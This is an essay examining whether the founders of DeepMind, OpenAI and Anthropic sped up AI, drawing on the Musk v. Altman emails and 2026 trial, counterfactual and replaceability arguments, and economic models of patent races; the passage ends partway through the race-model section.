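# Did the founders of AI companies speed up AI? OpenAI's founding and the race that followed

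## The companies, their founders and the charge against them

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the leading frontier labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. People who thought advanced AI might do terrible harm, perhaps wipe out humanity, helped start all three. They wanted careful people to be in charge of the technology when it arrived. Their critics think they sped up its arrival and that their companies set off a race that leaves everyone less time to be careful.

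In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report based on conversations with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) called it a paradox that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is the most obvious case. He compared AI to a demon in 2014, yet he was an early investor in DeepMind, sat on OpenAI's first board and launched his own company, xAI, in 2023, as Pastis recounted in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (2023). By July 2026 Musk was saying that founding OpenAI had unintentionally accelerated the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). An article in Salon (2024) made the same charge against Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.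 Tallinn had invested in DeepMind before he signed a public warning about a "dangerous race" in AI.

The usual defence is that somebody else would have built the same things at nearly the same time. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good), one writer finds it plausible that AI would have developed in much the same way without any input from people worried about its safety.

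Fear of AI is older than the AI companies, which contradicts the more cynical account that their bosses made up the danger to advertise their products. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel were key funders of the small field of AI safety before 2012. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a first-person history, also cites a 2016 survey of expert opinion in which the median respondent already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. It is therefore reasonable to take most of the fear as sincere. If anything, that makes the charge more serious, because people may have brought about the thing they were trying to guard against.

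### The technology

All of these companies work with deep learning. In older software, programmers wrote out the rules for each task. In deep learning, researchers instead design a general structure and let the data shape it, as OpenAI (2015) explained in the post announcing its founding. That structure is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Researchers train the network by feeding it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers to make the errors smaller.

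A large language model is a neural network that learns from text. During training it predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the model's numbers to make the correct word slightly more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can write its own passages. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned this way from Wikipedia articles, digital books and message boards. Metz and colleagues noted that it also tended to make things up. ChatGPT let users converse with a model of this type. OpenAI (2022) released it for free as a "research preview" to collect user feedback.

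Compute means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and also the hardware that supplies it. When Microsoft invested in the company, OpenAI (2019) observed that AI had made a striking advance every year since 2012, in fields as different as image recognition and robot control, and that all of these advances came from new uses of neural networks combined with growing compute. Compute is expensive. In 2015 OpenAI had expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of its $1 billion in pledges over the next few years, but by 2019 it was explaining why it needed a great deal of capital. xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, now holds more than 220,000 of Nvidia's AI chips. The charge covers funders as well as scientists because someone who pays for chips and salaries can change when a discovery is made without contributing any ideas.

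Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The companies' descriptions of it vary. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders wanted to build a machine that could do anything the brain could do. In 2019, OpenAI described a more demanding goal, a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one human. Anyone who claims that AGI will come five years early needs to specify which description they mean.

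Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, it listed three alignment aims: making large models more reliable, making it easier to see what happens inside them, and integrating human feedback more tightly into their development. Capability progress, meaning growth in what AI systems can do regardless of whether it makes them safer, was also part of the plan from the start. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as systems that are "more capable, general, and reliable".

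### Who founded the companies, and who paid

The dates below come mainly from R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). The sums come from the companies' own announcements where they published them.

| Date | Event | Founders and money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind starts in London | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found it; Thiel's Founders Fund, Musk and Tallinn are early investors | R&D World |
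| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Google pays $500 million to $650 million, depending on the account | R&D World; Metz and colleagues |
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a non-profit, a counterweight to Google | Sam Altman and Musk are co-chairs; they, Thiel, Reid Hoffman and others pledge $1 billion | OpenAI |
| July 2019 | OpenAI and Microsoft become partners | Microsoft invests $1 billion | OpenAI |
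| Summer 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | Dario Amodei leads the work at OpenAI, which now has Microsoft's money | Metz and colleagues |
| 2021 | Anthropic starts | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found it; Tallinn leads a $124 million round | Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Microsoft has by now put in another $2 billion | Metz and colleagues |
| July 2023 | Musk launches xAI | Musk recruits engineers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | R&D World |

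Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in the end, less than he had pledged. His stake in DeepMind had been about $5 million, and Thiel's firm, DeepMind's first major investor, put in roughly $2.25 million. Much larger sums followed. Google bought DeepMind for at least 200 times Thiel's initial investment, Microsoft reportedly added $10 billion to its OpenAI stake in January 2023, and Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google later that year. The individuals who worried about AI had mostly paid to get these companies started, while large technology companies paid for their growth. The case against those individuals therefore depends heavily on whether the large companies would have found similar companies to buy or invest in without them.

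Founders also could not easily take a company back once they had sold it. Hassabis and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, but Google kept the company.

As of December 2026, Anthropic, the youngest of the three, is ahead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranks Anthropic's newest model first of 74 in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, with a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second when it appeared in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and in May agreed to let Anthropic use the Memphis data centre, which xAI had built to compete with Anthropic.

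### What it means to speed AI up

To say that somebody sped AI up is to compare two dates. One is the date on which a capability arrived. The other is the counterfactual date, on which it would have arrived if that person or company had not acted. The speed-up is the counterfactual date minus the actual date. If a model as good as GPT-3 would have appeared in 2022 without OpenAI, then OpenAI's speed-up for that capability was about two years. (The 2022 is made up. Finding a defensible number is the hard part.)

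Comparing AI progress before and after OpenAI's founding can't show whether the company sped it up, because progress might have been just as fast without it. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates the problem with an American government programme called Scared Straight. The programme seemed to keep children out of crime, since those who went through it offended less afterwards. But offending had fallen faster among children who never took part, so the programme had made things worse. AI progress was quick after OpenAI was founded in 2015, but deep learning had already taken off in 2012, and there is no control group to show what would have happened without OpenAI.

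A speed-up also comes in two forms with very different consequences. In a one-off gain, a result arrives a year early and the old trend then continues, so that everything afterwards is a year early too. In a lasting change of pace, the whole field moves faster from then on, and the gap grows each year. Suppose a new company appears in year 0, and compare a one-off gain of one year with a permanent 25% increase in pace:

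| Milestone | Without the company | With a one-off gain | With a lasting change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 5 | Year 4 (1 year early) | Year 4 (1 year early) |
| B | Year 10 | Year 9 (1 year early) | Year 8 (2 years early) |
| C | Year 20 | Year 19 (1 year early) | Year 16 (4 years early) |

The two columns are identical at milestone A, so someone who studies only that milestone can't tell whether milestone C will come one year early or four, even if they get A exactly right. This matters for arguments about AGI, which often extend an estimate for one famous model to a system that nobody has built yet.

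The philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, calling the one-off gain an "advancement" and the lasting change a "speed-up". He adds that what looks like a lasting change of pace is often a one-off gain, because if a faster way of doing things is possible, somebody else would probably have found it later. His example is farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first only brought the date forward.

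Suppose the invented company raised the pace by 25% in year 0 by finding a better method, and its rivals would have found that method in year 5 anyway. Without the company, the field would spend five years at the old pace and the rest at the new one, reaching milestone C in year 17 instead of year 20 as in the table. With the company, it would still reach C in year 16, so the speed-up falls from four years to one. It is also one year for every later milestone.

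### Replaceability

That calculation depended on what the rivals would have done. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing at about the same time. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If this surgeon had turned the job down, another would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so the first surgeon saved fewer than 100 additional lives by taking the job.

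The same article says that its publisher now gives the idea less weight than it once did, partly because skilled jobs often stay empty when a candidate refuses them and no suitable substitute exists. 80,000 Hours expects replacements to turn up soonest in crowded fields, and AI went from having few people in it to being crowded very fast. In 2010, when Hassabis was looking for his first investors, few people were interested. By the end of 2012, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were bidding against one another for a professor and two graduate students. One answer is therefore unlikely to fit the whole period. An early investment in DeepMind may have been much harder to replace than a chatbot in late 2022.

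It also helps to specify what is being replaced. Another donor might have replaced Musk at OpenAI even if no other group would have founded a similar organization. Or another company might have scaled up language models, but two years later and without publishing its methods.

People do seem to judge one another this way. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked participants to judge cases such as a village that needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor to build a ship. If the village has four carpenters, four blacksmiths and only two tailors, their model gives the tailor more responsibility, because the tailor is harder to replace. The model matched participants' judgments well across three experiments. The ships always got built, though, so the results concern credit for a good outcome, while the charge against the founders concerns blame. Wu and Gerstenberg also note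 that people use the same reasoning to excuse themselves: "if I don't do it, someone else will". They cite an earlier experiment in which more participants would let a mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone.

I doubt that replaceability is as strong a defence as the founders' defenders think, for a reason the mouse experiment illustrates. Suppose the founders of five labs each say, truthfully, that the other four labs would have reached the same point anyway. Then no single founder changed the date much, but the five together were responsible for the whole change.

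### Three questions that people run together

Much of the public argument fails to separate three questions: whether the founders sped up AI, by how much, and whether that was bad.

Statements of intent to speed up AI are easy to find. In the joint press release about their partnership, Microsoft (2019) and OpenAI announced that they would "accelerate breakthroughs in AI". This is evidence against the claim that speed was never part of the plan. But companies don't always do what they announce, and the press release doesn't show when the same breakthroughs would have happened without the deal. If the founders did speed up AI, they could have done so by three weeks or by ten years, which would call for very different verdicts on the people involved.

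Race dynamics occur when fear of losing to a rival makes each developer move faster or take less care. One effect can occur without the other. A new competitor might barely change the date of AGI but still lead every developer to test its models less, in which case the founders would have done harm while hardly speeding up AI.

Whether speeding up AI is bad depends on what AI brings, and founders and critics often disagree more about values and forecasts than about history. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in his position. He said the benefits were huge and the goal was to reduce the downsides, not to stop or pause development. On that view, getting AI sooner may be good.

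Ord's simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Let *v* be how well things are going for humanity in a given year, and imagine shifting all future progress earlier by a short time *t*. If something external fixes the date of humanity's end, such as the sun burning out, the shift skips a period at today's level and adds an equal period at the final level. The gain is roughly (*v* at the end − *v* now) × *t*. If *v* is 1 per year today and 5 per year at the end, one year of advancement is worth about 4. But if humanity's end comes from its own technology, the end moves earlier as well. Nothing replaces the skipped period, so the change is about −(*v* now) × *t*, a loss of 1 in the same example.

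So the same one-year speed-up can be a clear benefit or a loss, depending on whether advanced AI could end humanity. Most of the founders believed it could, so Ord's model would count their speed-up as a loss. But the model moves all progress forward together, which real companies don't do. Ord allows that a shift could still do good if it advanced some areas more than others in a way that lowered the risk. For an AI company, that would mean bringing alignment research forward by more than the capabilities that make it necessary.

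## Why OpenAI was founded: the emails and the 2026 trial

The best evidence of what OpenAI's founders wanted is what they wrote to one another at the time. Much of it is public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024 and OpenAI published further emails in its own defence. A wish to beat a rival is relevant to the charge that they started a race, because race dynamics begin with what each developer believes about the others, but it doesn't prove that they brought AGI any closer. Unless otherwise noted, the emails below come from *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong.

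The founders wanted to reach AGI before Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014. They also wanted to stop any one company or person from controlling it. These motives are easy to confuse, because in 2015 Google was the company most likely to end up in control. But somebody who wants to spread power could be content with several labs at about the same level, while somebody who wants to be first has to get there before all of them.

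### 2015: a rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, with some kind of non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

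Altman made this argument, known as the replaceability defence, before OpenAI existed. But even if he was right that nobody could prevent AI, he could still have brought it forward by several years. In the released emails from that spring and summer, neither man asked whether another well-funded project would make AGI arrive sooner.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. His mission for the lab combined both motives, since he wanted it to build "the first general AI" and then use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Altman was also preparing a letter calling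 for AI regulation, and he suggested releasing it only once the lab was running.

By November the two men were discussing names for the new lab. Musk's first idea was "Freemind", which he meant as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field describes the email in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In the same exchange, Musk wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief".

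Greg Brockman, an engineer who is now OpenAI's president, described the company in less competitive terms. On 22 November he sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement and said he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk liked the draft but wanted it to announce much more than $100 million in funding, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He proposed $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't.

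Musk had chosen that figure by looking at competitors rather than by estimating what the research would cost. He ended up giving only a small fraction of it. In December he wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, which at the time meant recruiting from Google and Facebook. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers by the day of the launch. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that OpenAI would prevail if it could keep attracting the most talented people.

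### 2016: openness and the fear of losing

In the weeks after the launch, OpenAI's founders praised open-source AI, whose code and methods anyone may use. On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. OpenAI blacked out the sender's name when it first published the exchange. The copy from the trial, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), names the sender as Hassabis.

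Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had just hired from Google to lead its research, replied within the hour. He summarised the argument of an essay that Hassabis had linked to: if AI improves very abruptly once it reaches a certain level (a "hard takeoff"), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a lab that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, even if OpenAI didn't share the science. He called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

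Critics go a little too far when they take this exchange as proof that OpenAI deceived the public about openness. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact checker admitting that giving research away might not be best in the longer term, because some technology could be too dangerous to share immediately. The exchange is more damaging for what it shows about rivalry. OpenAI's leaders had accepted that publishing could become dangerous, but they decided to keep publishing for the time being because it helped them compete for scientists.

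Hassabis wasn't a neutral adviser either, since he ran the lab that stood to lose those scientists. Later that year, according to Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to talk because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong.

On February 19 Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" within two to three years might not pass 50% but would probably pass 10%. He asked his colleagues to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency" and to produce something significant in six to nine months, so that the best people would take notice. Three days later, while approving higher pay offers, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that year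 he complained that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing the Puppy Bowl.

These emails closely fit the definition of race dynamics, because Musk feared losing to a particular rival, DeepMind, and in the same messages asked his own side to go faster. That fear could start a race even though he badly overestimated how close DeepMind was to building AGI. DeepMind did not build it by 2019, and Sutskever had told Musk at the time that nobody could build it yet because the field lacked key ideas.

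Musk had some idea that the plan could backfire. When he asked Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer that April, he described OpenAI as a non-profit for developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By December, though, he worried that it was too slow. Field reports that he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake because it had reduced the sense of urgency.

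### 2017: whose AGI?

OpenAI spent much of 2017 training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and its researchers found that larger experiments kept producing better play. Sutskever had told Musk in 2016 that large computing clusters mattered less than ideas, but on 12 July 2017 he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, a research group inside Google separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000.

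Sutskever also thought AGI might be near. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected researchers to find that algorithm within another two to four years. He then listed what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field each year, more GPUs, more people and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". This was a plan for leading the field, and none of the four items was safety research. OpenAI did employ a safety team, and Sutskever was making a case for money, which may explain the emphasis.

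Competition was also changing the plans for OpenAI's structure. In July Musk forwarded a news story about China's ambitions in AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, which was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and suggested that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit making both AI and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project. OpenAI (2024) later cited these emails to argue that Musk wanted a for-profit company as much as anyone did.

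The founders then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the job of chief executive, although he said his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", said they feared it too, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

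Musk answered nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and he refused to fund OpenAI further until they made a firm commitment to stay with the non-profit.

The letter is the strongest evidence that the founders' fear of concentrated power was more than an excuse for competing with Google. In it, Sutskever and Brockman raised that fear about their own largest donor, knowing they might lose him. Their objection was probably sincere, but it also favoured them, since they were negotiating over their own shares at the time. They admitted in the same letter that the prospect of a financial return had influenced them and was why they hadn't pressed the question of control earlier.

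### 2018: Musk gives up on OpenAI

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told his co-founders the same day that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought only a big expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's own AI work could change that.

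Brockman's reply contains the clearest argument against racing in the correspondence. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. But he also proposed growing the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, and building a massive data centre and custom AI chips.

OpenAI wrote the same compromise into its Charter that April. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough.

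In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told him there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis [Hassabis] down", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk doubted that he could do much about it. He left OpenAI's board that month.

On 26 December he gave OpenAI's leaders his verdict. Without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he put the probability of its being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." Even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed billions a year. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he added. (OpenAI had hidden the name in its own release, and the trial exhibit restored it.)

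Three years after the launch, Musk was still measuring OpenAI by its distance from DeepMind. His verdict also complicates the case against the 2015 founders, because if he was right, their work hadn't yet changed who was likely to reach AGI first. Microsoft invested its $1 billion seven months later. Much of any speed-up OpenAI caused therefore depended on decisions people made after Musk left, though they couldn't have made them if nobody had founded the company.

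### Was there a single careful project to break up?

A more serious accusation is that OpenAI wrecked a better plan. On this account, people who worried about AI had been gathering around DeepMind, which would hire the best researchers, build a long lead and then use it to be careful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and others have told versions of this story.

Hassabis does seem to have wanted something like this. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, describes a hope of managing the risks by getting the best AI developers onto a single team. People sometimes compared such a team to the Manhattan Project, and Altman used the same comparison for his own team. In a chapter called "Out of Eden", Mallaby writes that OpenAI's founding was "the moment when the serpent brought evil into the garden" for people who believed in the single-team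 vision.

Hassabis also had a personal grievance. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they asked for an outside board on safety and ethics. The board met in August 2015 at SpaceX's headquarters, with Musk and Hoffman attending. They listened to DeepMind's plans. Mallaby, telling Hassabis's side, writes that they then used what they had heard to double-cross him.

In June, about two months before the meeting, Musk had emailed "Agree on all" in reply to Altman's plan for a rival lab. If he said nothing about it to Hassabis, the complaint is stronger, because he was sitting on a safety board for a company he already intended to compete with. But the timing also weakens the complaint, because the meeting can't have given him the idea.

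Hassabis could have kept a promise to slow down near the end only if Google had let him. Google owned DeepMind and later refused to let it go. The safety board had no known power to make Google do anything, and it never became a regular institution.

Google's own AI work was split between DeepMind and Google Brain. Sutskever believed that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and he had heard that DeepMind's researchers ran out of computing time when Brain was busy. Facebook had its own AI lab before OpenAI launched, so Altman expected in October 2015 that Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't donate. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that Facebook had 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in pre-trial testimony that the company had been looking for a way to take part in the breakthroughs.

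However, Google's lead was very large. Nadella agreed that it had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, and Karpathy estimated in 2018 that it produced about a third of all research in the field. A lead that size might have given a careful leader some room to slow down. So OpenAI may have made a single project harder to assemble, although none existed for it to break up. It took some of the few people such a project would have needed, and Hassabis lost two powerful allies, Musk and Hoffman, to it.

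### The early objections

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander saw the danger at the time. Hassabis sent Musk Alexander's essay "Should AI be open?", published on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander argued that openness helps if AI improves gradually and is easy to control, because many people will have similar systems and nobody can use the only one to seize power. But if AI improves suddenly and is hard to control, he argued, openness favours whoever takes the least care.

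A careful lab that is two years ahead of everybody else can spend up to two years on safety and still finish first. If it publishes all its methods, it loses that lead, and a less careful group using the same methods can overtake it while it works on safety. Alexander thought this danger outweighed the benefit of preventing a monopoly.

OpenAI's founders argued that having many AIs would provide protection. Altman said in an interview at the launch that most people are good and that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Brockman made the same argument to Wired a few months later, saying that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This is sensible if defenders have time to respond and can repair the damage, but it fails if one system can do something irreversible before the others react, which was the case Alexander had in mind. In his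 private reply to Hassabis's warning, Sutskever accepted much of Alexander's reasoning, and in its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons.

By then OpenAI's openness had already helped its main competitor, Google, which it had been founded to counter. In July 2017 Sutskever reported with some pride that Google's DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run obstacle courses. In January 2018 Karpathy told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Nobody has measured how much time such borrowing saved.

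Ben Hoffman, another blogger, made a broader objection in "OpenAI makes humanity less safe" in April 2017. He argued that if OpenAI's work mattered for building superintelligent AI, its existence made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. He added that publishing the results made things worse by helping groups that cared less about safety. His objection to OpenAI's existence still applies if OpenAI stops publishing, so it has held up better than the objection to openness.

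The founders' answer to Hoffman was that having only one leading lab was also dangerous. Musk wrote to an aide in April 2016 that AI was a double-edged sword, and that the wise course was to make sure no single company or person controlled it. "That is why we created OpenAI," he wrote. The strength of this answer depends on whether a careless race is worse than an unaccountable winner. But a second lab reduces the risk of a single winner only if it keeps up, and keeping up makes the race faster. Musk's own demands for urgency illustrate the problem Hoffman described.

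The harshest criticism came from Yudkowsky, who later wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the harm the OpenAI launch did to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, people who took the danger seriously had been starting to cooperate, and Musk destroyed that by making the question who would own the technology. He also blamed the launch for spreading the idea that everyone should have their own powerful AI, which made anyone who wanted to limit the technology's spread seem to want it for themselves.

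There is good evidence that trust was poor after the launch, but it was also poor before. By January 2018 Brockman was describing the Partnership on AI, an industry body for cooperation on AI's effects, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". But Brockman also testified in 2026 that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Musk also had a reason to distrust Google, Hassabis's employer. By his account, its co-founder Larry Page had shrugged off the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. If that is accurate, cooperating with Google meant accepting that a man with those views could have the final say. Yudkowsky's charge that the launch reduced cooperation is therefore plausible, but he probably overstates how much cooperation there was to destroy.

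### The trial

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the non-profit he had paid for, and Microsoft of helping them. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, on the stand, traced OpenAI's founding to Page once calling him a "specieist" for favouring his own species over machines. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in large part to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis.

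Musk's story fits the emails only loosely. It may well explain why he was receptive, but Altman proposed the lab in the first email about it, and Musk's reply gave little sign that he had a plan of his own. The two had probably talked before then, but nobody has a record of those conversations.

Altman told the jury that the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Brockman testified that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in the early years and was "very consistent and fixated".

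All this testimony came from people with a lot at stake. Musk ran a competing AI company and needed to convince the jury that others had stolen a charity. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers had reason to emphasise the rivalry with Google, because their defence was partly that OpenAI had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026).

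The emails are better evidence, because most of them predate the dispute. But they have gaps, because lawyers on both sides chose which ones to put forward and the founders tended to move delicate subjects to the phone. When Zilis pressed Musk about slowing Hassabis down, Musk replied that it was best to talk by phone that night.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year legal deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal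 after losing case against OpenAI*).

He was right that the jury never reached the merits. It didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman had bound OpenAI to a charitable purpose, or whether they had broken such an obligation. Even a verdict on every claim wouldn't have settled whether the founders had brought AGI any closer, because the claims were about what they owed to Musk and to the charity.

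## Does a second competitor bring the date forward? Models of races

OpenAI's founders set out to compete with Google. Since the 1970s, economists have used models of patent races to study whether a new competitor makes a discovery arrive sooner. In these models, several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it wins a prize. None of the models can predict when AGI will arrive, but they are useful for working out how a newcomer could change the date or leave it unchanged.

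### The arithmetic of a discovery race

Suppose a lab has the same chance of success, *h*, in every year that it keeps trying. Its average wait is then 1/*h* years. If *n* labs work independently and each has the same *h*, their chances add up, and the average wait for the first success is 1/(*n* × *h*). (Strictly, *h* is a rate rather than a probability, but the difference is small for the numbers used here.)

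All the figures in this table are invented:

| Case | Success rate of each lab | Combined rate | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 5% a year | 5% a year | 20 years |
| A second lab joins with its own staff and money | 5% a year | 10% a year | 10 years |
| Half of the first lab's staff leave to start the second | 2.5% a year | 5% a year | 20 years |
| Two labs each work harder because of the other | 7% a year | 14% a year | about 7 years |

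The second lab brings the date forward by ten years if it adds resources to the field, by about thirteen if it also provokes its rival, and not at all if it only divides the resources already there. Real newcomers usually do a mixture of these. OpenAI, for instance, brought in new donors but also hired from Google.

The ten-year figure overstates the newcomer's importance, because it applies only when one lab was already working on the problem. With the same 5% rate, a third lab would cut the average wait from 10 years to 6.7, and a fifth from 5 years to 4. Google Brain, DeepMind and Facebook all had AI labs before OpenAI launched, so OpenAI was not the second competitor. On this arithmetic alone, the founders of an early lab bear more responsibility for speeding up AI than the founders of a late one.

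The effect of splitting a lab could also be larger or smaller than the table suggests. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, set out conditions under which the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms. Firms in their model can run several projects at once, so one large firm may run the same projects that several small firms would have run. Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the ‘Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms’*, disputes that this holds in a wide range of situations. For OpenAI, the issue is whether Google would have let the same scientists run the same experiments if they had stayed.

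### Do rivals make each lab spend more?

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its whole research programme at the start. A rival then lowers a firm's chance of winning but not its costs. Each firm in the model therefore invests less as more firms join, but the discovery still comes earlier on average because the additional firms more than make up for the smaller budgets.

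Lee and Wilde (1980), in their own *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how firms pay for research. Their firms mostly pay as they go and stop once any firm wins. A strong rival therefore shortens the time a firm expects to pay, which makes a bigger yearly budget less of a burden, and it also makes a slow firm more likely to lose. Each firm spends more as rivals join, the opposite of Loury's result.

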